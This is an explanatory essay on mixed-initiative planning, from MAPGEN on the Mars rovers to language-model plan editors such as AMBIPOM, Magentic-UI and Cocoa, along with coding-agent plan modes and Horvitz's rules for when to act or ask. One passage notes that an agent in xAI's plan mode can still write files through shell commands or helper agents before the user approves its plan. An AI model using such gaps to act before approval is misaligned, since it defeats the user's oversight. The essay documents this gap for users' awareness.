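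This work fell to the Tactical Activity Planner, an operator who built the plan with MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* why the system's designers rejected the usual arrangement, where a person loads the goals, presses a button and waits for a finished plan. The operator had to defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists before they would approve it, and early tests showed that a fully automatic plan was too hard to analyse in the time available. The designers also saw no practical way to write down everything that makes a plan good, such as which cuts would hurt the scientists least or how hard the plan would be to turn into commands.

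### An editor and a reasoner

MAPGEN joined two existing programs. APGEN, a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), showed the plan on screen and let the operator change it. It placed each activity at a fixed time, simulated the plan to calculate the resources it would use, and flagged problems. It couldn't work out how to fix them, so MAPGEN used EUROPA, a reasoning program from NASA's Ames Research Center, to do that. EUROPA treated start times, end times and durations as variables and kept track of the constraints between them. Each program had its own database, and a change in either updated the other.

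Some constraints came from the flight rules, such as the rule that the arm must not move while the rover is driving. Others came from the scientists and changed daily, such as a request for several atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. APGEN had no convenient way to enter these requests, so the designers built a separate Constraint Editor. The planner also added its own constraints. For example, since the arm could not move during a drive, the planner chose which of the two activities came first. The designers called these choices "expedient" because another order might have worked just as well.

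Once the order of activities is settled, each remaining time constraint limits the time between two moments. EUROPA stored these limits as a network in which it could quickly detect conflicts.

Suppose a spectrometer reading, P, takes 60 minutes and a set of images, Q, takes 30. Q may start only when P has finished, and both have to fit into a window of 80 minutes. Let p and q be their starting times, in minutes after the window opens. Then

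0 − p ≤ 0 (P can't start before the window opens),

p − q ≤ −60 (Q starts at least 60 minutes after P),

q − 0 ≤ 50 (Q starts early enough to finish by minute 80).

If we add the three lines, p and q cancel and leave 0 ≤ −10, which is false, so no choice of starting times can work. The activities need 10 minutes more than the window allows. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for such networks, finds these contradictions by looking for loops of constraints whose limits add up to less than zero. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the network.

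There are at least two ways to resolve the conflict. The planner can drop the lower-priority activity, or the operator can shorten P to 50 minutes. With the shorter P, P starts at minute 0, Q starts at minute 50, and both fit exactly.

Suppose P is worth 10 points and Q is worth 6. Dropping Q leaves 10 points. Shortening P by 10 minutes to keep Q is better if P loses less than 6 points. A scientist may know that 50 minutes of data are nearly as good as 60, or that anything under an hour is useless. The planner has only a duration and a priority for P, so it can't distinguish these cases.

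### Priorities and a limit on effort

A real plan had many activities to place and many possible orders to try, and the operator was waiting, so MAPGEN gave up completeness for speed. As it searched, it tracked how much effort each activity took. When an activity exceeded its effort limit, which depended on its priority, the planner rejected it and went on with the others.

Arithmetic proves that P and Q can't both fit in the 80-minute window. When MAPGEN rejected an activity, however, a longer search might have found room for it. An operator who knows this should probably try to place an important activity by hand before giving it up. If the screen reports only "rejected", she may conclude that the activity can't fit into the rover's day, when the program had only stopped searching.

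### Changing one activity without disturbing the others

Now suppose the operator shortens P to 45 minutes, which leaves 5 minutes to spare. P can start at any time from minute 0 to 5, and Q from minute 45 to 50, as long as Q still waits for P to finish. EUROPA stored these ranges, so each plan on the screen was one of many valid plans.

When the operator dragged an activity along the timeline, MAPGEN kept it within its permitted range and moved the other activities as little as possible. If activity P starts at 0 and activity Q at 46, and she drags P to 3, Q must then start between 48 and 50. The program moves Q to 48, the nearest permitted time. If Q had started at 49, it would have stayed there.

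MAPGEN kept a reference schedule with the latest position of every activity and chose the valid plan that departed from it least. It updated the schedule after each change, so adding an activity in the afternoon wouldn't reshuffle a morning the operator had carefully arranged. The reference schedule didn't have to be valid, so she could place activities roughly where she wanted them, even if they overlapped, and ask the planner for a valid plan close to that arrangement.

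Ordinary dragging preserved the order the planner had chosen for activities that couldn't overlap, so moving one of them later pushed the next one along. To reverse this order, the operator used a "super-move". MAPGEN took the activity out of the plan, set aside the planner's ordering choices, and looked for a place as close as possible to where she had dropped it. If it found none, it left the plan unchanged. The scientists' constraints still applied, so a super-move could not put Q before P.

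### What the operators used and avoided

MAPGEN offered the operator three degrees of control over planning. "Plan all" left everything to the search. "Plan selected goals" let her choose a few requests to add to the existing plan. "Place selected goals" took a single activity and an approximate time, and searched for a valid plan that put the activity near that time.

"Plan all" scheduled close to the largest possible number of observations, but the operators rarely used it. They couldn't explain the structure of its plans at the approval meeting, and the plans often did badly on preferences that nobody had encoded. Instead, they often used "plan selected goals" to add a few goals at a time, inspecting the plan after each addition. Bresina and colleagues report that repeating this produced a result similar to the fully automatic search's. But the operator now understood the plan, and she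 had a complete one ready at almost any moment.

The main benefit of working in small steps seems to have been what the operator knew at the end. That matters more to someone who must justify a plan to scientists than to someone who only needs a truck to leave on time. The evidence consists of the designers' observations, without a count of commands or a comparison of finished plans. It still carries weight, because the operators declined the quickest option on the menu even though they were short of time. The mission also kept using MAPGEN, which was still producing the rovers' plans after more than two years, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*.

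### What the designers learned

The clearest lesson was that the planner needed to give better explanations, especially when it couldn't do something. MAPGEN could display a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which its designers called a "nogood". The conflict between villages B and C is comparable. For P and Q, the nogood consists of the two durations, their order, and the start and end of the window.

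Operators found these sets useful while editing the scientists' constraints. During planning, however, a set could contain hundreds of constraints, because it included the planner's own ordering choices and the many small parts of each activity. At that stage, only the developers used the sets, to find bugs. They later tried collapsing the parts of an activity into its total duration and merging chains of familiar constraints, which typically made a set about ten times shorter. An operator would still have to read 30 items from a set of 300 under time pressure. The designers therefore considered summarising the planner's ordering choices as well, and letting the operator expand any part of the summary that puzzled her.

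A second shortcoming was that operators could state requirements but could state preferences only in very limited ways. A scientist could ask for three images of the atmosphere between 30 minutes and 6 hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Adding preferences requires a rule for combining them. Suppose one plan satisfies two scientists' wishes to degrees 9 and 3, and another to degrees 6 and 5. The first plan has the higher total, 12 to 11, but the second is better for the less satisfied scientist, who gets 5 instead of 3. The designers were working with methods for maximizing the total and for maximizing the lowest score, and the choice between them is up to the mission's staff.

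Users also wanted to break rules temporarily while they rearranged a plan. EUROPA could not reason about an inconsistent plan, so MAPGEN always kept the plan consistent. The designers had worked out a way to switch rules off and on but never got to build it. Users also asked for a way to freeze part of a plan so that the planner would not change it.

Finally, the designers wanted MAPGEN to answer questions about trade-offs, such as what would have to be removed or shortened to make room for another set of images. In the example, the answer is "10 minutes of P", and the number already appears in the contradiction 0 ≤ −10. An operator who saw it could ask the spectrometer's scientists whether they could spare 10 minutes, which is a much better question than whether they would mind losing the images.

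### Sharing the work differently

O-Plan2, a planner from the University of Edinburgh, could prompt its operator for help, which MAPGEN never did. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* describes an agenda that lists everything still unsettled in the plan. Both the person and the program can take items from it or add items for the other to handle, and neither is in charge by default.

At the depot, one such item might be "which village comes second?" The dispatcher can choose C, rule out B, rank the two, or leave the choice to the program. If she chooses C, O-Plan2 keeps the excluded options as a separate alternative so the search can return to them. She makes her choices in a "what-if" copy, which she can abandon.

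O-Plan2 also separates people's roles. One person assigns the task, another works on the plan, a third can help decide which agenda item comes next, and domain experts define the possible actions. A dispatcher at a small depot might fill all these roles herself, but the distinction would still show whether she was changing the plan or the rules behind it. The design also separates permission to plan from permission to execute, so a coordinator could let the system plan trips to A and C in detail but carry out only the trip to A. Tate presents this mainly as an architecture. The system had only simple authority management at the time, and the paper includes no test with users.

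PASSAT, from the research institute SRI International, lets a person start with an outline. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues built it for military special operations, and *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* names disaster relief as another suitable field. PASSAT's library of templates breaks large tasks into smaller ones. A user can apply a template, write her own steps, or sketch a few tasks at different levels of detail and have the program propose ways to complete the sketch. If the sketch can't be completed, PASSAT points out the problems and suggests repairs for her to choose from.

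Unlike MAPGEN, PASSAT allows a plan to break a constraint. Suppose a driver finds a spare can holding 1 unit of fuel. The dispatcher sketches "B, then C", which needs 11 units, and PASSAT flags the plan because its model still has 10. She can tell it to disregard the fuel limit. The designers expected such overrides when a user has newer information, when a constraint is too strict for the situation, or when she only wants to explore an idea. But if somebody has already emptied the can, the override would let her send out the truck without enough fuel. A record of her reason would help later readers of the plan tell an informed override from an experiment.

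*RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) goes further and lets the person write the plan while the program criticises it. The system helps a fire chief plan the response to a fire. It lists steps that every successful plan must include, checks the draft, and on request repairs it or suggests how to continue. A repair keeps the chief's actions in their order and inserts others around them. If the dispatcher drafted "B, then C" with 10 units of fuel, the plan would fail such a check at the second trip, because only 5 units would remain. Inserting a refuelling stop would repair the plan if the model included refuelling as an action.

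RADAR can also explain a suggestion by showing where its model differs from what it assumes the user believes. In one example, the model requires the chief to alert a fire station before sending its large engines or its rescuers. The user accepts the correction about the rescuers but rejects the one about the engines, and RADAR plans again with the revised model. This would help with the flooded road to C, because the dispatcher could correct the fuel cost itself instead of rejecting each plan that depends on it.

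MAPGEN's operators decided when to start the search and mostly gave the planner a few goals at a time, so the paper overstates the contrast with RADAR when it puts MAPGEN's planner "in the driver's seat" and casts its users as advisers. A clearer difference is when the two systems enforce the rules. MAPGEN prevents an invalid plan from arising, while RADAR lets the person write one and then find out why it fails.

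Fire chiefs are hard to recruit for experiments, so Grover and colleagues tested the idea on university students planning a course of graduate study. They compared four versions of a program called iPass. One checked whether each step was possible, another suggested steps, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Checking and suggestions reduced planning time and increased satisfaction. A fire chief would most want to know how many invalid plans the checks would have prevented, but the experiment can't show this because even participants without help could submit only a plan that met the degree requirements.

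### Which changes can a planner make quickly?

In all of these systems, a person may ask to add an action or swap two, then wait for a reply. Behnke, Höller and colleagues calculated in *Change the Plan* (2016) how difficult such requests are in the worst case.

Small changes are easy in classical planning, where a plan only has to be executable and reach the goal. If the dispatcher has "A, then B" and wants to replace B with C, the program simulates the two trips and finds that the plan works. If she wants to add C instead, the program tries it in each of the three possible positions, and the truck runs out of fuel every time. The work is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

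In hierarchical planning, which PASSAT's templates use, a plan must also result from breaking down its tasks in permitted ways. "Supply A" might consist of loading the boxes, driving out, unloading them and driving home. If someone deletes the unloading, the truck can still carry out every remaining action, but it brings the boxes back. The program must therefore check whether the changed list of actions could still have come from the templates. This check is NP-complete, so a program can quickly confirm a suitable breakdown if given one, but no known method always finds one quickly.

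| Request | Classical planning | Hierarchical planning |
|---|---|---|
| Add, remove or replace one action, with no other change | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Put one action before another, with no other change | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Put one action before another, with up to k changes to the plan | Not covered | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Find any plan with two given actions in a given order | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
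| Complete a sketch | Not covered | Undecidable in general |

PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and NEXPTIME-complete problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. "Undecidable" means that no program can always give an answer. In this case, a search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may never stop if none does. The problem for sketches becomes decidable, though still NEXPTIME-complete, if no task can reappear among its own parts.

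These are worst cases, and some look more alarming than they are. The difficulty of the request with k changes comes mainly from k, and Behnke and colleagues suggest that a limit of ten or fewer might be manageable in practice. The result for putting one action before another assumes that a partly ordered plan is good enough if at least one complete ordering of its actions works. If every ordering had to work, the problem would be solvable in polynomial time.

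The results suggest that an interface should try the smallest change first. When the dispatcher asks for C before A, the program should swap the two and check the plan. It should consider other changes only if that fails, starting with a few, and show her what else it has altered. Behnke and colleagues also recommend small changes because she has to understand the new plan.

Larger searches need a time limit, and the reply should distinguish "here is a plan", "no plan exists" and "no plan found in 20 seconds". After the last reply, the operator can wait, try something herself or ask for less. MAPGEN largely followed this division of labour. It checked times continuously in the background, a fast calculation, and started a search only when the operator asked.

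The program can reject the addition of C after three short simulations, but she probably wants to know which village she would have to give up for it. To answer that, the program has to search through other plans. An interface could show the rejection at once and look for alternatives while she reads it.

### A route on Mars from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had helped to plan. Claude's task was to choose waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

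JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how a model planned the rover's route. The model analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The account does not state who chose the destinations, but the mission's staff presumably did, since JPL led the demonstration and used the model for the route.

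Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, before sending them to Mars. They checked more than 500,000 variables to test whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA's published image of the second drive shows seven waypoints and the rover's actual track closely following the planned one.

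Human drivers determined the opening stretch of the second drive, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead, according to the caption of NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. This qualifies JPL's summary, which credits the AI with a safe route "without the input of human route planners". The NASA page also shows "keep-in zones", where the rover's own driving software must stay when it chooses a path. The software compares possible paths from moment to moment, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* illustrates. The drive therefore combined decisions by the drivers, the language model and the software on board.

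Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes one change that staff made to the model's draft, while NASA's pages don't list the changes. According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work, and JPL's engineers needed to make only minor changes. The drivers divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did.

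Like the dispatcher who remembered the flood, the drivers had information that the planner lacked. The digital twin might not have filled that gap, since a simulation can be wrong about sand that its data describe poorly. Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. Neither NASA nor Anthropic has published a comparison of Claude's routes with ones that human planners drew over the same ground, so it is hard to judge how much of that time would still be saved after a careful review.

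## How can a person change a plan written by a language model?

Perseverance's drivers could refine one stretch of Claude's route and leave the rest alone, because a route is a series of points on a map. Many plans that language models write are harder to change one part at a time. They mix searching, calculating and writing, and later steps use what earlier steps found, so a change to one step can break another without anyone noticing.

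### A plan as a graph

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a research prototype that shows these dependencies on screen by drawing a plan as a graph of boxes joined by arrows. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents, which handle code, arithmetic, web searches and common sense. Each arrow carries a result from one subtask to another that needs it. The arrows never form a loop, so no subtask has to wait for its own result. A language model writes the first version of the plan.

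Suppose the dispatcher asks a system like this to prepare tomorrow's deliveries, and it returns five steps:

| Step | Task | Uses | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the state of the roads | Nothing | Road reports |
| 2 | Calculate the fuel for each round trip | Road reports | Fuel costs |
| 3 | Look up what each village is short of | Nothing | Shortages |
| 4 | Choose two villages | Fuel costs, shortages | The choice |
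| 5 | Write the driver's instructions | Road reports, the choice | Instructions |

The graph shows that step 3 doesn't have to wait for step 2, though a plain numbered list would suggest that it does. The graph also shows that step 4 never receives the road reports.

With AMBIPOM, the dispatcher can change this plan by editing the graph herself or by describing the change in words. If she edits the graph, she can make a small change, such as deleting one arrow, or a compound one, such as merging several steps. If she uses words, she can address the whole plan or only a part she has selected.

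Let P be the current plan, Δ an edit to the graph, f her feedback in words and S the part she has selected. The new plan P′ is then

P′ = apply(P, Δ) if she edits the graph,

P′ = planner(P, f) if she gives feedback on the whole plan,

P′ = planner(S, f) ⊕ (P \ S) if she gives feedback on the selected part.

P \ S is the plan without the selected part, and ⊕ means reconnecting the rewritten part to it. In the first case, the program makes exactly the change in Δ. In the second, the language model writes a new plan and may alter any step. In the third, the model rewrites only what she selected, and the program leaves the rest unchanged.

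Here is each kind of edit on the five-step plan:

- **Small edit.** She changes step 3 to "look up what each village is short of and when it will run out". Nothing else changes. If she deleted step 3 instead, the program would obey, and step 4 would have no shortages to work with.
- **Compound edit.** She merges steps 1 and 2 into "find the fuel cost of each trip". The merged step must still produce the road reports, because step 5 uses them, and AMBIPOM preserves such outside connections. She can also split a step in two. In either case she can write the new steps herself or have the language model write them.
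- **Feedback on the whole plan.** She types "keep 1 unit of fuel in reserve, and tell the clinic in B when its insulin will arrive". The model rewrites the plan, tightening step 4 and adding a step that sends the message.
- **Feedback on a part.** She selects step 4 and types "put medical shortages first". The model rewrites step 4 and has to keep its inputs and output.

### Better controls, but not better plans

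He and colleagues expected the more advanced controls, compound edits and feedback on a selected part, to help people produce better plans. They tested this on 13 people from one industrial research lab, most of whom used language models constantly. Each participant received eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, with ready-made plans that could contain errors. Participants had to revise each plan until it gave the right answer. They used AMBIPOM for four questions and a simpler version, with only small edits and feedback on the whole plan, for the other four.

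The results did not support the hypothesis. Participants got 71.2% of the answers right with the simpler version and 63.5% with AMBIPOM. Their plans also scored slightly higher for completeness with the simpler version, 2.90 against 2.81 out of 3. With 52 answers per version, the difference in accuracy is 37 right answers against 33, too small to show that the advanced controls did harm. But nothing in the results suggests that they helped people reach the right answer.

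Participants rated the mental effort of editing the graph lower with AMBIPOM (3.9 out of 7) than with the simpler version (4.4), even though they took about the same time with both and made about 50% more edits with AMBIPOM.

Most participants combined the controls, asking the model in words for a large change and then repairing the details by hand. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method, but participants used it when they wanted to know exactly what would happen. One participant compared feedback on the whole plan to rolling dice and avoided it because the model might ruin a plan that was mostly right.

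The participants' messages suggest why easier editing didn't produce better plans. Of the 178 messages they typed to the planner, 169 were instructions, such as "split this node", and only 9 described what was wrong. People had usually worked out the repair before typing. The model saved them some work in redrawing the graph, but they still had to find the faults themselves.

Participants also checked results less carefully as a session went on. Early on, they recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. This finding rests on the researchers' observations, not a count of checks, and some participants worked for almost three hours. Still, it fits the wider evidence on how well people catch bad plans. He and colleagues also report that trust rose from 3.6 out of 7 before the study to 5.5 afterwards, but the comparison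 is shaky because the first question was about information from language models in general and the second was about AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting.

### Why rewriting only a part fails more often

A person who has found a fault in a plan still needs the model to repair it. To test this step separately, He and colleagues introduced known faults into 200 correct plans, producing 1,150 damaged versions, and paired each with an instruction describing the repair. The benchmark measures whether a model can follow a good instruction but doesn't test whether a user would have thought of it.

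GPT-4o repaired each plan by rewriting all of it, rewriting a selected part, or generating a sequence of small edits for a program to apply. In a fourth version, it rewrote only the selected part but could see the rest of the plan. For the arithmetic questions, the researchers also ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers.

| Method | All repairs | Correct a step's description | Add a missing step | Merge parallel steps |
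|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole plan | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| Rewrite a selected part | 54.5% | 90.0% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Rewrite a part, with the whole plan in view | 65.7% | 88.0% | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Generate a sequence of edits | 55.3% | 90.7% | 26.8% | 16.7% |

These percentages overstate how well the edit sequences work, because they leave out repairs that the program could not apply. There were 53 such cases out of 250, typically because a later edit depended on how earlier ones had changed the plan and the model failed to keep track of those changes. If those cases count as wrong answers, the figure for edit sequences drops to about 44%. The figure for rewriting a part hardly changes, since few of its repairs failed in this way.

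Rewriting one part left the rest of the plan unchanged, because the program doesn't let the model edit the rest. The rewritten part nearly always fitted back into the plan, and only 28 of 1,150 attempts across the whole benchmark failed at that stage. Most of the wrong answers came from plans that fitted together properly but computed the wrong thing.

Suppose the dispatcher selects step 4 of the five-step plan and types "leave out any village whose road may flood this afternoon". The model is given step 4 with its two inputs and its output, and it has to keep those inputs and that output. It can write "choose two villages whose roads won't flood", and this new step will fit where the old one was. But the road reports still go only to steps 2 and 5, so the agent that carries out step 4 has to guess which roads will flood. A model rewriting the whole plan could add an arrow from step 1 to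 step 4 to supply the reports.

The table fits this explanation, since partial rewriting did well when the repair lay inside one step and much worse when it involved several connections. AMBIPOM was designed to hide the rest of the plan from the model, because irrelevant detail made the model more likely to break the required format. Showing the model the whole plan raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.7%.

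Accuracy fell when the model could also change the connections around the selected part, evidently because it made new mistakes there. It dropped to 18.7% when the model couldn't see the rest of the plan, and to 50.6% when it could. Some of the gap between whole and partial rewriting may also come from the wording of the instructions. Those for the whole plan identified steps by number, while those for a part referred only to the selection.

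The participant who worried about the rest of the plan was probably too pessimistic. For every type of repair, when the model rewrote the whole plan, it left on average at least 97% of the steps outside the repair unchanged. However, the benchmark's instructions were exact, and a vague request such as "make this safer" gives a model many more reasons to rearrange the plan.

A person can read an edit sequence and check it more easily than a new version of the whole plan. An example is "Give step 2 to the arithmetic agent." For repairs like this, which only reassign a step, the edit sequences were always valid and gave 86.0% correct answers, the same as rewriting the whole plan. A system could use edit sequences for simple changes and rewrite the plan for larger ones.

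He and colleagues also collected faulty plans that they hadn't deliberately damaged. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each wrote 200 plans, of which 51, 28 and 5 were faulty. Another 16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's plans couldn't be read by the program. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 play the user for GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51 faulty plans. Feedback on the whole plan led to correct answers for 20 of them, while feedback on a part did so for 1. Natural faults tended to involve several mismatched inputs in the same plan, so there was often no single part to select.

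As models improve, people will presumably spend less time repairing missing arrows and more time adding information the model couldn't know, such as the news about the flood. These additions also depend on the connections between steps. He and colleagues recommend that, before applying a change, systems show how it connects to the rest of the plan and warn about missing inputs. In the flood example, a warning that step 4 mentions road reports but doesn't receive them would be enough.

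### Changing the plan after work has begun

The dispatcher may see what is wrong with a plan only after part of it has run. Two other research systems, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, let people step in at that stage. Both show the plan as a list instead of a graph, but they differ in when control passes between the person and the system.

Magentic-UI, a system built at Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025), works on the web, runs code and handles files. If a request is unclear, it first asks a question. It then shows a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. It runs nothing until the user accepts the plan. Its designers considered writing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible, but many users couldn't have read them.

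After that, she can pause the work at any time and adjust the remaining steps. She can also take control immediately by clicking in the agent's browser, and hand it back when she has finished. The agent can ask her for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. If it decides it needs a new plan, she has to approve that one too.

Magentic-UI also uses action approval. Its developers sorted the agent's actions into those that are always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always needs the user's consent to upload a file, but never to scroll. A click on a button might only open a menu or might buy something, so a language model decides whether it needs consent.

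*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines planning and execution in one activity, designed to help scientists with the literature. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, picks one of several proposed plans and edits its steps like any bulleted list. She also assigns each step to the agent or to herself. For example, the agent might search for papers while she decides what they have in common.

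In Cocoa, a user can run the steps one at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. When a step finishes, she can edit its results as well as the plan, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises it. She can also go back, change an earlier step and run the plan again from there. If her change makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

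| | Magentic-UI | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can edit | The steps, and the state of the agent's browser | The steps, who does each one, and the results of finished steps |
| What starts the work | Accepting the whole plan | Running one step or all of them |
| When control passes to the user | When she pauses or uses the browser, when the agent needs help, and before risky actions | At steps she has assigned to herself, after any step if she chooses, and when the agent fails |
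| What happens when the plan changes | She approves the new plan | Cocoa may replace later steps, which she can edit again |

At the depot, Cocoa's approach would let the dispatcher correct the road reports after step 1, before the fuel calculation uses them. In Magentic-UI, she would have to notice the error and pause the agent in time. But Cocoa's extra stops are of little use to someone who has nothing to add.

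### Simulated users and real ones

The most impressive results for Magentic-UI come from an experiment in which language models instead of people played the user. The experiment used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions call for web searches, files and sometimes code. The agents answered 30.3% correctly on their own and 42.6% when a stronger language model played the user. They answered 51.9% correctly when the user was played by the same model as the agents but had notes that included a human-written solution plan for each question. The agents asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the stronger model and 10% with the model that had notes.

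Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any time. That seems too optimistic. The simulated user with the notes also supplied the final answer whenever the agents had none, which happened in 18% of tasks, and the notes often contained the correct answer. The designers told the simulated user not to reveal it while guiding the agents, and this mostly worked. But an unknown share of the 21.6-percentage-point gain may come from those final answers rather than better plans. Real users also get tired and don't usually have the solution.

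The study with people was much smaller and didn't measure whether their involvement improved the results. Twelve participants spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They gave it 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only 5 agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

Participants often edited plans before accepting them, usually to add personal preferences. Changes made while the agent was working were less reliable, and one participant complained that the system seemed to have a set idea of what to do. Some also found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. Four wanted to return to a finished step, correct it and continue from there, which Cocoa allows. People do not always step in when an interface lets them. Another participant saw that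 the agent was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

Sixteen real users, all researchers, each tried Cocoa on one question from their own work and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent on another. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. The study found no significant difference in ease of use or in how useful the results were. Similarly, AMBIPOM's controls lowered effort without improving plans.

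In the recordings, participants in the chat condition spent 54.1% of the session reading output and 3.1% asking for corrections to it. With Cocoa, they spent 33.6% reading and 15.2% working on the results. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (32.6%) and reassigned 15. Because the study compared Cocoa with a chat window, it doesn't show whether the advantage came from moving freely between planning and execution or simply from having a plan to edit.

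In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading, writing and decisions about strategy. One kept the last step, which concerned the project's new idea, because they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. A single session may therefore underestimate how many steps people want to do themselves, at least among researchers, who often enjoy the work and have to answer for it.

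### What current products let people change

Everyday products offer fewer ways to edit a plan. Gemini Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report, shows the user a research plan before the work begins. She can click "Edit plan" to update it or "Start research" to go ahead, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. To edit the plan, she describes the change she wants, such as an addition, as Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* explains. In AMBIPOM's terms, this is feedback on the whole plan, the method that did best in the benchmark. A report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, so a user who starts with a bad plan loses little more than that time.

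Developers who build on the same research agent can let the user revise the plan over several rounds. The documentation for Agno, a third-party toolkit, describes a setting that makes the agent return a plan instead of a report. The developer leaves this setting on while the user revises the plan, then turns it off to start the research.

Coding agents have more reason to show a plan first, because they change files that other people may depend on. xAI's agent can enter plan mode without being asked when a task looks ambiguous. It explores the code, drafts a plan and opens it for review. According to xAI's *Plan Mode* (last updated in July 2026), the user can then approve the plan, request changes, comment on selected lines, or quit. The comments resemble AMBIPOM's feedback on a selected part, except that xAI doesn't promise to leave the other lines unchanged. The review appears even if the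 user has told the agent to approve all its own actions.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has a plan mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions normally start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Someone who wants to see a plan before the first edit has to switch modes. Snowflake's coding agent also begins work immediately by default and produces a plan for approval only in a separate, read-only mode, according to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

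Even in "plan mode", an agent may change files before the user approves its plan. xAI's version blocks the agent's editing tools, but the agent can still run shell commands that write to files, and the block doesn't apply to helper agents it starts. A user who needs the files to stay untouched while she reads the plan has to restrict shell commands and helper agents separately. Approval alone doesn't ensure that the agent will follow the plan.

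## When should the system decide alone, and when should it ask?

A plan mode stops the agent at a point its developer chose in advance, whether or not the user has anything to add. A system can instead decide whether a question is worth the interruption. To do this, it needs to estimate how likely it is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how valuable the user's time is.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

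*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the classic rule: the system should choose the option with the highest expected value. Let p be the probability, given the system's evidence, that the user wants something. Each option has one value if she does and another if she doesn't, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p.

Suppose the dispatcher forwards a message about the insulin shortage in B to the planner without comment. She may want B in today's plan instead of C, or she may just be filing the message. The outcomes could score as follows:

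| | She wants B today | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change the plan | 10 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Ask her | 8 | 8 |

If the planner can't ask, changing the plan is worth 10p and doing nothing is worth 10(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the planner should act above that threshold. In general, the threshold is

p* = L / (L + B),

where L is what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing, and B is what a wanted action gains. If an unwanted change would strand the truck and score −30, L rises from 10 to 40 and the threshold rises to 0.8.

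If the planner can also ask, it needs two thresholds instead of one. With the scores in the table, it should do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and change the plan if p is above 0.8. If a mistake scores −30, the planner should be 95% sure before it changes the plan without asking. If the dispatcher is so busy that asking scores only 5 in both columns, the range for asking disappears.

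Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut used the text of each email to estimate whether the user would want to schedule something, then opened the calendar, asked her or left her alone. Users could change the scores or set the two thresholds directly. If LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week, which is often better than guessing or asking. The paper includes no test of whether people were better off with these thresholds than with simpler ones.

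If a user ignored LookOut's question, it disappeared after a while and did little harm. The rule needs more work when other people are waiting for the answer.

### The assistants that cancelled the wrong meetings

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software assistant called Friday. Friday most often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. It could ask the user, decide for itself or delay the meeting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the group arrived at a workable design. Adjustable autonomy means that the degree of control can change while the system runs.

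The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask first. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers therefore made Friday decide by itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes.

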